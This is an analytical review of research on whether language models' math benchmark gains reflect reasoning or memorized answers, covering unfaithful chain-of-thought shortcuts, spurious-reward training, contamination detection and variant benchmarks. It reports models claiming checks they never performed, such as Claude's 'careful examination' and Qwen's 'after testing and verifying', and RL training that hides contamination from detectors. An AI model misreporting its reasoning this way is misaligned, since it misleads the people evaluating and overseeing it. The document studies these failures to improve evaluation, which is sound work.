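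3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched on, answered eight yes-or-no questions about the steps. One asked whether a step made an obviously invalid deduction. Together, the questions covered whether the mathematics was correct, whether the step supported the final answer, and whether it resembled a shortcut.

A step became a candidate only if all eight answers matched those expected for a shortcut. The researchers then read every solution that contained a candidate. They had good reason not to rely on the judge alone, because it flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) in published solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 5.9% of the steps written by Qwen 72B, the weakest model in the study.

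The table gives the number of solutions with a confirmed shortcut, divided by the number of problems the model answered correctly.

| Model | Thinking | Correct, of 215 | With a shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 114 | 5 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 172 | 2 | 1% |
| Qwen 72B | No | 41 | 10 | 24% |
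| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 115 | 1 | 1% |

The paper's own percentages for the two Qwen models differ from these, apparently because it divided each count by the other model's total.

In every pair, the thinking model had the lower rate of shortcuts. Claude had more steps in which to take a shortcut with thinking, but reviewers confirmed shortcuts in only 10 of 3,726 steps, compared with 21 of 1,261 without thinking. The DeepSeek counts are too small to show much. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that many of Qwen 72B's cases were due to incompetence, since it made errors throughout.

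They also can't prove that the other models were taking shortcuts rather than making honest mistakes that happened to lead to correct answers. To investigate, they had each model judge its own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without thinking, called 17 of its 21 confirmed flawed steps (81%) illogical, compared with 7% of its other steps. So it could often recognize a bad step when it read one, but a model may be better at checking an argument than at writing one.

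### How a false step can reach the right answer

One of the printed shortcuts comes from a 2015 Putnam problem, which asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) that can be the side lengths of a triangle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, starts from the sum over all triples, which involves the divergent series 2 + 4 + 8 + ⋯. The model wrongly applies the formula for a convergent geometric series and writes −2. Its final answer, 17/21, is nevertheless correct. Carrying the calculation through with −2 also gives 17/21, so the model need not have recalled the answer.

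With −2 in place, the sum over all triples is −2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/4. A solver must then subtract the triples in which one side is at least as long as the other two combined. By the same formula, these contribute −4/3 when *a* is the long side, 3/14 when *b* is, and 5/84 when *c* is. The result is

−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

The formulas are valid when 2 is replaced by a small enough number, and the final expression remains correct at 2 because the sum over triangles still converges there. A rigorous solution would have to explain this, and without that explanation Claude's argument is invalid. But the step can produce the answer, so the written account may well be faithful to how Claude reached it.

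A 1963 problem is a more doubtful case. The task is to find the integer *a* for which *x*² − *x* + *a* divides *x*¹³ + *x* + 90. Qwen 72B's solution tries *a* = 2, wrongly describes the roots of the quadratic as roots of unity, and includes the claim that 2 works "after testing and verifying", but shows no testing. The answer doesn't follow from the false statement about the roots, so the model may have memorized the answer. It may also have guessed, since there are few candidates. Setting *x* to 0 and then 1 shows that *a* must divide both 90 and 92, which leaves only 1, −1, 2 and −2.

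### The 2024 Putnam as a control

To test whether contamination was responsible, Arcuschin and colleagues used the Putnam exam held on December 7, 2024, after the training cutoffs of all their models. The latest cutoff was November 2024, the date Anthropic gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The first problem on that exam asks for which positive integers *n* there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with

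2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

The answer is *n* = 1. To rule out every larger *n*, Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng (2024), in *Solutions to the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, suppose that a solution exists and divide out any factor that *a*, *b* and *c* all share. If *n* = 2, then *a*² + *c*² is a multiple of 3. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so *a* and *c* are both multiples of 3. Then *b* is too, which contradicts the assumption that the three numbers share no factor.

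If *n* is at least 3, the equation forces 3*b*ⁿ to be even, so *b* is even. Then 2*a*ⁿ is a multiple of 4, so *a* is even, and 4*c*ⁿ is a multiple of 8, so *c* is even. Again all three share a factor.

With thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer but no such argument. It found a solution for *n* = 1, although the values it listed don't match the ones in its arithmetic. For *n* = 2, it tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which would require *c*² to be 3.5. After this one failure, it claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that no *n* above 1 works.

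The exam was held after the model's cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. It could have guessed *n* = 1, since that case is easy and equations like this seldom have solutions in higher powers. The claim of careful examination is misleading whether the model guessed the answer or remembered it.

Arcuschin and colleagues report 91 correct solutions by this model to 10 of the 12 problems. The judge flagged shortcuts in 17 of these solutions, and manual review confirmed 14, or 15% of the correct solutions. On the older problems, the rate was 19% (13 of 69). If recall caused most of the shortcuts, they should have been much rarer on the new exam.

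The comparison is rough, however. Even if all the solutions were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points. They aren't independent, because the control includes several attempts at each problem, and one problem prone to shortcuts could account for many of the 14. If shortcuts occurred on 2 of the 10 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such problems would be about 3% to 56%.

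The control also used a different judge, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluating its own solutions in non-thinking mode. When it did the same for the older problems, it flagged 53 of the 69 correct solutions, far more than the 13 confirmed cases. On the new exam it flagged only 17 of 91. Either the new solutions contained fewer dubious steps or the two runs applied different standards, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

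The numbers and the choice of questions also have problems. The paper describes five attempts at each of 10 problems, which can give at most 50 correct solutions, not 91. If the true total were 50 or fewer, the 14 confirmed cases would be at least 28% of the total.

The control also seems to have been easier to guess. According to Bhargava and colleagues, two of the 12 problems have yes-or-no answers and another asks only for a proof. Any 10 of them must include at least one of those three, while the main set excluded yes-or-no questions.

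The control rules out the claim that unfaithful shortcuts occur only on remembered problems, unless the new exam was in the training data. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a stated training cutoff makes such a leak less likely but doesn't exclude it. The control can't show that contamination has no effect on the rate of unfaithful shortcuts, or that any particular older solution wasn't recalled. It also covers only one of the six models, so it gives no direct evidence about the others.

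### Shortcuts that end in wrong answers

A follow-up on the older problems is better evidence against recall as the main cause. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used a shortcut and had it solve each one twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of these reached the right answer. Of the 9 solutions without a shortcut, 8 were correct.

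A model that had firmly memorized these answers should usually have been right even when its steps were poor, so memorized correct answers can't explain most of the new shortcuts. The sample is small, and a model might recall a weakly memorized answer on some attempts but not others. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model guesses when it can't find a proof, and its guesses are often wrong.

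Applying the correctness filter to these 26 solutions would have hidden 12 of the 17 shortcuts, because it keeps only solutions with correct answers. Remembered problems are most common among the solutions it keeps.

### How the filter magnifies contamination

Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems and a model remembers the answers to 40 of them. It gets 95% of those right, and 50% of the other 160. Filtering for correct answers keeps 38 remembered problems and 80 others. Remembered problems make up 20% of the benchmark but 32% of the filtered sample (38 of 118).

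Suppose also that a flawed step appears in 40% of the correct solutions to remembered problems, where the model writes steps toward an answer it already has, and in 5% of the rest. The expected number of flawed solutions is

0.40 × 38 + 0.05 × 80 = 15.2 + 4 = 19.2

The study would report a rate of 19.2/118, or about 16%, which is more than three times the rate on unfamiliar problems. If remembered problems had kept their original 20% share, the rate would have been 12%, so the filter adds about 4 points to the distortion that contamination already caused.

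The effect grows as the problems get harder. If the model could solve only 10% of the unfamiliar problems, the filter would keep 38 remembered problems and 16 others, and the reported rate would be about 30%. The filter is therefore risky to use on the Putnam, particularly with a model that solves a third of the problems or fewer.

The filter can even create a gap between two equally faithful models. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet remembers the same 30 Putnam problems with and without thinking, and always solves them. These would make up 43% of its 69 correct solutions without thinking, but only 26% of its 114 with thinking. At the flaw rates above, the study would find shortcuts in 20% of the correct solutions without thinking and 14% of those with thinking, even though thinking had not changed the flaw rate on either kind of problem.

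That can't fully explain the gap the study found. Under these assumptions, the number of flawed solutions would rise with thinking, from about 14 to 16, because the model solves more problems. The confirmed number instead fell from 13 to 5.

Researchers could avoid this selection effect by also reviewing wrong solutions, as in the 26 repeat attempts. But the sample would then include many more honest mistakes, and reviewers would have to read the solutions to tell these mistakes from shortcuts.

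### Proofs by newer models

All six models in the Putnam study date from early 2025 or before, so its rates aren't reliable estimates for current models. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives some idea of how newer models write proofs. Experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Many of the proofs scored about 0.75, short of the 0.9 needed to pass, because they were plausible and well organized but had a few subtle, fatal gaps. The models did best in subjects such as complex analysis, where proofs often follow a standard recipe.

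A gap of this kind can look much like the missing argument for *n* ≥ 2. But graders who mark the whole proof don't first select for a correct final answer, so a model gets little credit for remembering only the answer. These proofs fell short of the full marks a memorized proof would get, which suggests that the models constructed at least part of the argument themselves.

The strongest models of 2026 write proofs with fewer gaps. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders also mark full proofs, so its solutions to problems at that level must contain very few illogical steps. A correctness filter would also introduce little bias there, because a model that solves nearly every problem has almost no wrong solutions to discard. On problems that are still hard for these models, the filter would again favor the ones they remember.

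## When training gains on math benchmarks are recall

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method, filters solutions by correctness much as the Putnam study did. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer against the key, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the most popular version, a solution's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program doesn't check the steps, so a recalled answer gets the same reward as one the model worked out.

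In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt the common conclusion that a model reasons better when its benchmark score rises after such training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on a public set of math problems, using rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
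|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards seldom helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on new problems. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, held after the model's release, every reward except the one for correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. One problem on the exam is worth 3.3 points.

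A reward decided by coin flip carries no information about which solutions are right, so the training must have brought out something Qwen already had. That could be stored answers, a useful method, or just a tendency to reply in the expected format.

### Learning the chat format

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that format accounted for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that has not been trained on conversations, and its accuracy fell sharply when the problems were put in Qwen's chat format. Reward training largely restored the accuracy the model had on the plain problem text before that training. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained on the chat format, improved very little.

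Changing the prompt can raise scores nearly as much as training with coin-flip rewards. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a meaningless prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if researchers claim training improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

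Wu and colleagues take the return to the plain-text score as a sign of recall, but fixing the format would also restore any real problem-solving ability the model already had.

### Training on fresh arithmetic

Format did not explain everything, so Wu and colleagues considered two other explanations. Qwen might have seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of the problems in MATH-500 from partial text. Or it might be good enough at mathematics to benefit from even a useless reward. In that case, they reasoned, random rewards should also help on unpublished problems.

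They built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. One five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which is about 8,586.0004.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, in a separate run, on 700 ten-step ones, holding out another 300 of each length for testing. With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and passed the model's best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards and wrong labels made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the rewards were inverted to favor wrong answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from leaked problems rather than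 mathematical strength.

That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen with everything, but long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than whether answers leaked. On a competition problem, a model can gain a lot by more often choosing a method it already knows. A ten-step expression offers little choice of method and requires a long, precise calculation, which Qwen does badly. If random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do, they should help where it tends to be right and do little for long arithmetic, whether or not any answers leaked.

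The scoring was also different. Since a model almost never gets a long decimal exactly right, Wu and colleagues used a graded reward for correct-reward training:

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the right one (the published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). In the example above, a model that skipped the complicated middle term and added 45² and 81² would answer 8,586 and earn a reward of 0.9998. An answer of 8,500 would still earn about 0.5. The reported results are average rewards, so some of the improvement could come from closer estimates.

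A more direct test would give the trained model MATH-500 problems with new numbers. Among the results so far, the 2025 AIME comes closest to this, and the small gains there favor recall. But those problems are hard for Qwen, so using a familiar method more often might not have been enough to solve them.

### Programs that never ran

Shao and colleagues think the rewards led the model to make more use of a method it already had, reasoning in code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, which the model could not run. It got 60.9% of those problems right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

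They also produced much of the gain without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. When they rewarded boxed answers only in solutions without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But the gain from wrong labels on MATH-500 remained under the same restriction, so code can't be the only thing the training brought out.

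Writing code may itself be a form of recall. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen wrote a short program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and answered 3√13. The digits are correct even though the program was never run, as with the 601 in the problem about triples. If Qwen learned such problems from pages with code solutions, writing code could be how it retrieves the stored answer. In that case, more code would mean more recall, and Shao and colleagues would have obtained the same measurements.

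There is also evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses a method to solve common benchmark problems. Shao and colleagues report that its accuracy on them holds when the numbers are changed, which stored answers can't explain.

### Why a coin flip changes anything

Under random rewards, the weights average out to zero, so they should not push the model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move a token's probability in one round, typically to 20% above or below its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. They argue that this asymmetry favors tokens that are already likely. In their experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain with clipping off.

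Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect is too small to guide learning. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attribute the reported gains partly to flaws in evaluation.

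Chen and colleagues think that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model already is on the problems. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek R1's outputs, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run later collapsed, but runs with clipping also improved. They offer this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result can't rule that explanation out.

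Their mathematical argument also doesn't explain why strong models' scores go up. By their formula, if 8 of 16 solutions are right, random rewards are expected to destroy all 4 units of the signal that would favor right solutions. If 12 are right, they are expected to destroy all 3 units. The formula may still help explain why training is less erratic for strong models.

### Gains without leaked answers

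*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, has the best evidence that random rewards can work without contamination. It uses KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete the text of any puzzle in the benchmark's "Operation" category, even when given 80% of it. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

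| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 38.6% | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 26.4% | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Format only | 55.3% | 31.5% | 37.2% | 68.8% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation. They also raised Llama's score there, although they had lowered its score on MATH-500. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work when a model can already find the right answer within several attempts.

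Some of this may again be due to format, since rewarding format alone raised Qwen's Operation score by 10 points. The rule also fails on another KOR-Bench category, where training on wrong labels lowered both models' scores even though the researchers had classed it as a strength of both. Still, the Operation results weaken the argument from RandomCalculation, because they show that a meaningless reward can raise a score without any sign of leaked problems. They don't rule out recall on MATH-500, where Qwen had clearly memorized much of the text.

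### Looking for the stored answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. As training on wrong rewards continued, perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the problem. In Llama and OLMo 2, both rose. Yan and colleagues call the divergence in Qwen a paradox and take it as a sign that training had strengthened a direct link from problem to stored answer.

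They traced the link to particular layers. In their account, layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval, and later layers adapt to carry the answer to the output. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on a group of "leaked" MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on LiveMathBench, the newer set that Qwen couldn't complete from memory, stayed at 70%.

The label "leaked" is questionable, however, because Yan and colleagues applied it to any problem the model got wrong before training and right afterward. That would include problems the model solved by switching to a better method or fixing its format. In the layer experiment, the untrained model already got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 problems right.

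In a later test of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, a detector flagged 79 as likely recall. It flagged none of the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench problems. When Yan and colleagues halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for the 79 flagged problems, 19 answers became wrong. This is fairly good evidence that some of the gain depends on a mechanism specific to familiar problems. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, either because the model didn't recall them or because it could recall them in another way.

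The study also found that Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, completes benchmark problems from partial text much as Qwen2.5-Math does, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B don't.

In another model family, contamination entered through the reinforcement learning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing benchmark matches from the data for a late stage of pretraining, but Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage whose data contained no duplicates, and it reached 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last 4.5 points to the copied puzzles. The rewards were correct in this case, so a random-reward experiment on another model would not have revealed the problem.

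### Reading a rise in score

The cause of the Qwen gains remains disputed. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the question open but says the studies agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can give Qwen large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

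A training run with random rewards can serve as a placebo. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so most of its 29.1-point gain is weak evidence that it learned from the answers. On Operation, correct rewards beat random ones by 28.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which is much stronger evidence of learning. Comparing against the placebo removes the effects of format and of general practice at writing answers, but not the effect of having test items in the training set, as with Olmo 3.

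Even a gain from correct rewards may only make existing successes more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. In the same way, a model that recalls an answer on one attempt in four could learn to recall it nearly every time. Training can also reinforce superficial rules of thumb, which *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found was often why scores rose on two scheduling and sequence problems.

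*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that contamination can also hide a real improvement, by inflating a model's score before training and leaving little room for it to rise.

Training reward is an even poorer guide to whether reasoning has improved. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong labels earned an average reward 149% higher than one trained on clean labels, because the wrong labels matched answers the first model already favored. That model's reasoning became shorter and its accuracy fell.

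Longer chains of thought are also ambiguous evidence of better reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that chains lengthen because long ones split a problem into finer steps and so are right more often on average, but that on simple problems the extra length may be only a habit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a more encouraging case. On the hardest MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and made the chains longer and clearer, and a measure of how much the answer depends on the steps rose from 0.23 to 0.51. These changes may well reflect better reasoning, but a model that learned to recite stored MATH solutions in full would also write longer chains and depend on them more.

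Testers should check for contamination before reinforcement learning, because the training can hide it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that researchers deliberately trained on test problems. Before reinforcement learning, a detector distinguished seen problems from unseen ones with a score of 91%, where 50% is chance. After 280 steps, the detector did little better than chance, and the model's benchmark scores had risen.

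## Rewriting known problems

Reinforcement learning can erase the signs that contamination detectors look for, but testers can still test for memorized answers by editing a known problem so that its old answer is wrong, then seeing whether the model solves it. The usual edit produces a same-structure variant, which has new numbers or wording and a different answer but can be solved with the same steps. A model can't solve this variant by recalling the old answer, but it may still do so by recalling the method. To check whether a model applies a memorized method blindly, testers write a changed-structure variant, in which a small edit makes the usual method fail.

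### Choosing the new number

Changing the numbers in a problem sometimes leaves its answer unchanged. In the AIME problem where Claude Opus 4.5 jumped to 237, the task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has least common multiple 2025, then add the fraction's numerator and denominator. Suppose a tester replaces 2025 with 400. The probability depends only on the exponents in the prime factorization, and these are the same for 2025 = 3⁴ × 5² and 400 = 2⁴ × 5². The answer is therefore still 237, and a model that had memorized it would pass.

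Replacing 2025 by 675 = 3³ × 5² works better. This number has 4 × 3 = 12 divisors, which form 4,096 subsets. Nine of the divisors are not multiples of 27, eight are not multiples of 25, and six are multiples of neither, so the count is

4,096 − 512 − 256 + 64 = 3,392

The probability is 3,392/4,096 = 53/64, and the answer is 117. A reply of 237 would be strong evidence of recall, since no likely slip in the new calculation would produce it. A reply of 117 would show that the model can solve this kind of problem, even if it learned how from a published solution to the original. It wouldn't show that the model had worked out 237 on the original.

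For a changed-structure variant, the tester could keep 2025 and ask for the probability that the elements of the set have *product* 2025. The old method counts sets that contain a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25, but {3, 25, 81} contains both and has product 6,075. A solver now has to list the ways of writing 2025 as a product of different divisors. There are 14 without the divisor 1, and including 1 gives another 14, so 28 of the 32,768 sets qualify. The probability is 7/8,192 and the answer is 8,199.

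A reply of 237 to this version is weaker evidence of a stored answer than the same reply to the version with 675, because the model might have missed the one changed word and solved the original problem correctly.

### From a problem to a template

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) automated the creation of MATH variants that keep the structure of the original problems. It replaced each problem with three short functions: one picks the inputs, one writes the question, and one computes the answer.

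One MATH problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. They are adjacent in 2/7 of the arrangements, so the answer is 5/7. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of *n* letters with exactly two E's, where *n* is between 6 and 16, and computes the new answer, (*n* − 2)/*n*. GPT-4 solved the original problem and one of its three variants. Running all the programs with one random seed gives a complete new test, which the researchers call a snapshot.

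Their main measure is the relative drop in accuracy, the "reasoning gap":

gap = (original accuracy − functional accuracy) / original accuracy

A problem counts toward functional accuracy only if the model solves the original and all three variants. GPT-4 scored 25.98% on the originals and 10.82% on functional accuracy, so its gap, the relative drop between the two scores, was 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

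The rule can produce a gap without any contamination. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version of every problem would get all four versions right only 41% of the time, which is a gap of 49%. The gap also can't be negative, so inconsistency always counts against the model. Inconsistency was probably not the main cause here, because Srivastava and colleagues found a gap almost as large with a single snapshot.

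The prompts matter more. Srivastava and colleagues used a few plain examples and did not ask for a chain of thought, which is why GPT-4 solved only a quarter of MATH. Memorized answers help most when a model can't write out its reasoning, an effect the Zero-CoT Probe later used, with variants as a reference set. The researchers expected better prompting to shrink the gaps.

However, reused problems made the measured gap smaller. Of the 541 problems that counted toward GPT-4's functional accuracy, 239 had no real variants because the researchers could not generalize them and reused the originals. Excluding these would raise the gap to about 72%.

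### Faulty templates and faulty keys

A template can also make a problem harder in ways its author didn't intend. SIXTEEN is a familiar word, but a model solving the variant must count the letters in a random string, which is awkward for a system that reads text in multi-letter tokens.

Another template starts from a problem about two spinners, one with four sections and one with five, and asks for the probability that the two results multiply to a two-digit even number. GPT-4 solved the original, whose answer is 7/20, but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three variants, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original was spurious. However, the printed program can generate questions about products of up to ten digits. It can also add extra labels to the first spinner while the question still describes "four equal sections", and declining to answer such a contradictory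 question doesn't show that a model memorized the original.

Matching a mistake in the original answer key is another possible sign of recall, since a model that works the problem out should get a different answer. Srivastava and colleagues cite the equation √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, which has the solutions −2 and 1, although the key lists only 1. They found that some models gave the imprecise answers in such keys, and that the matches disappeared in corrected variants. But squaring both sides gives 3(*x* + 2) = (*x* + 2)², and a solver who divides by *x* + 2 loses the solution −2, as the person who wrote the key may have done. A match with a wrong key is strong evidence of recall only when no common error explains it.

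### Renaming the variables in Putnam problems

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 problems from the Putnam competition, set between 1938 and 2023, and programs that generate variants of 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points less on the variants, a relative drop of 46.8%. The other 18 models also did worse on the variants, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap.

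Of the 100 programs, 37 change constants in the problem. The other 63 change only variable names and phrasing, so the answer stays the same. Like the version with 400, these 63 can't detect memorization if the model still retrieves the stored answer after the rewording.

They still seem to have contributed to the drop. If o1-preview originally solved 41.9% of the 37 problems with new constants, failing all of them afterward would lower its overall score by only 15.5 points. The remaining 4 points would have to come from problems whose answers had not changed. Perhaps the model's memory depended on the exact wording, which would fit Nwadike and colleagues' definition of memorization as near-exact reproduction that typically survives only small changes to the surface of a text. But Lan and colleagues found that a Qwen model kept most of its advantage on MATH problems after rewording, so memory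 doesn't always depend on exact wording. Unusual variable names may also just make a problem harder to follow.

Gulati and colleagues also altered 221 of the 522 originals, adding a step so that a program could grade the result. For example, a 2016 problem asks which positive integers *n* have a certain property, and the answer is 1 together with every *n* that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The benchmark version asks for the sum of the first *k* such integers, which is 2*k*² − 4*k* + 3. A model that had memorized the official answer would need only some easy algebra to finish.

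### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). The team turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, using prompts that included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. The last column of the table comes from another of their tests, which adds an irrelevant clause to each problem.

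| Model | Originals | Variants | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drops. They also hypothesized more broadly that models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

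In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object that the drops could easily be due to chance, because a score on 100 problems is imprecise. Gemma2-9b-it got 87 right, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 92%, and its score on the variants falls just inside that range. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

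Two of those four results look like errors in the paper's data. GSM-Symbolic lists identical averages and standard deviations on the variants for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a variant score, despite scoring 61% and 74% on the originals. If someone copied these figures from one row to the next, Gemma-7b's apparent sharp drop and Llama3-8b's apparent improvement are not evidence of how either model performs on the variants.

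Ivanova and colleagues found that scores were lower overall on the variants in two sets of seven models, each from a different family or line, with one-sided *p*-values of 0.023 and 0.039.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they and their critics disagree about what reasoning is. They argue that a pupil who understands a problem will still solve it if the name in it changes from Anna to Maria, so an ideal reasoner's results on a given question should not vary at all. They therefore treat the variation among the 50 versions as a finding in itself, but accept that under their critics' assumptions the declines are not statistically significant.

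The reply is reasonable as a claim about consistency, but it doesn't help show contamination. Evidence that a model had seen the originals would have to show that it is more likely to solve them than the variants. If a model is inconsistent from one version to the next, its score on the single original version of each problem is partly luck, so sampling error can't be ignored.

### Larger numbers

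The variants may also involve harder arithmetic. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The published template requires a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, so it can't generate the original problem.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect by testing two models on plain addition. Phi-3.5-mini had an 86.6% chance of getting all three operations right with numbers close to the original and an 82.1% chance with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9-point drop in the model's score on the variants. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates are for one template, and other templates may have changed the numbers less.

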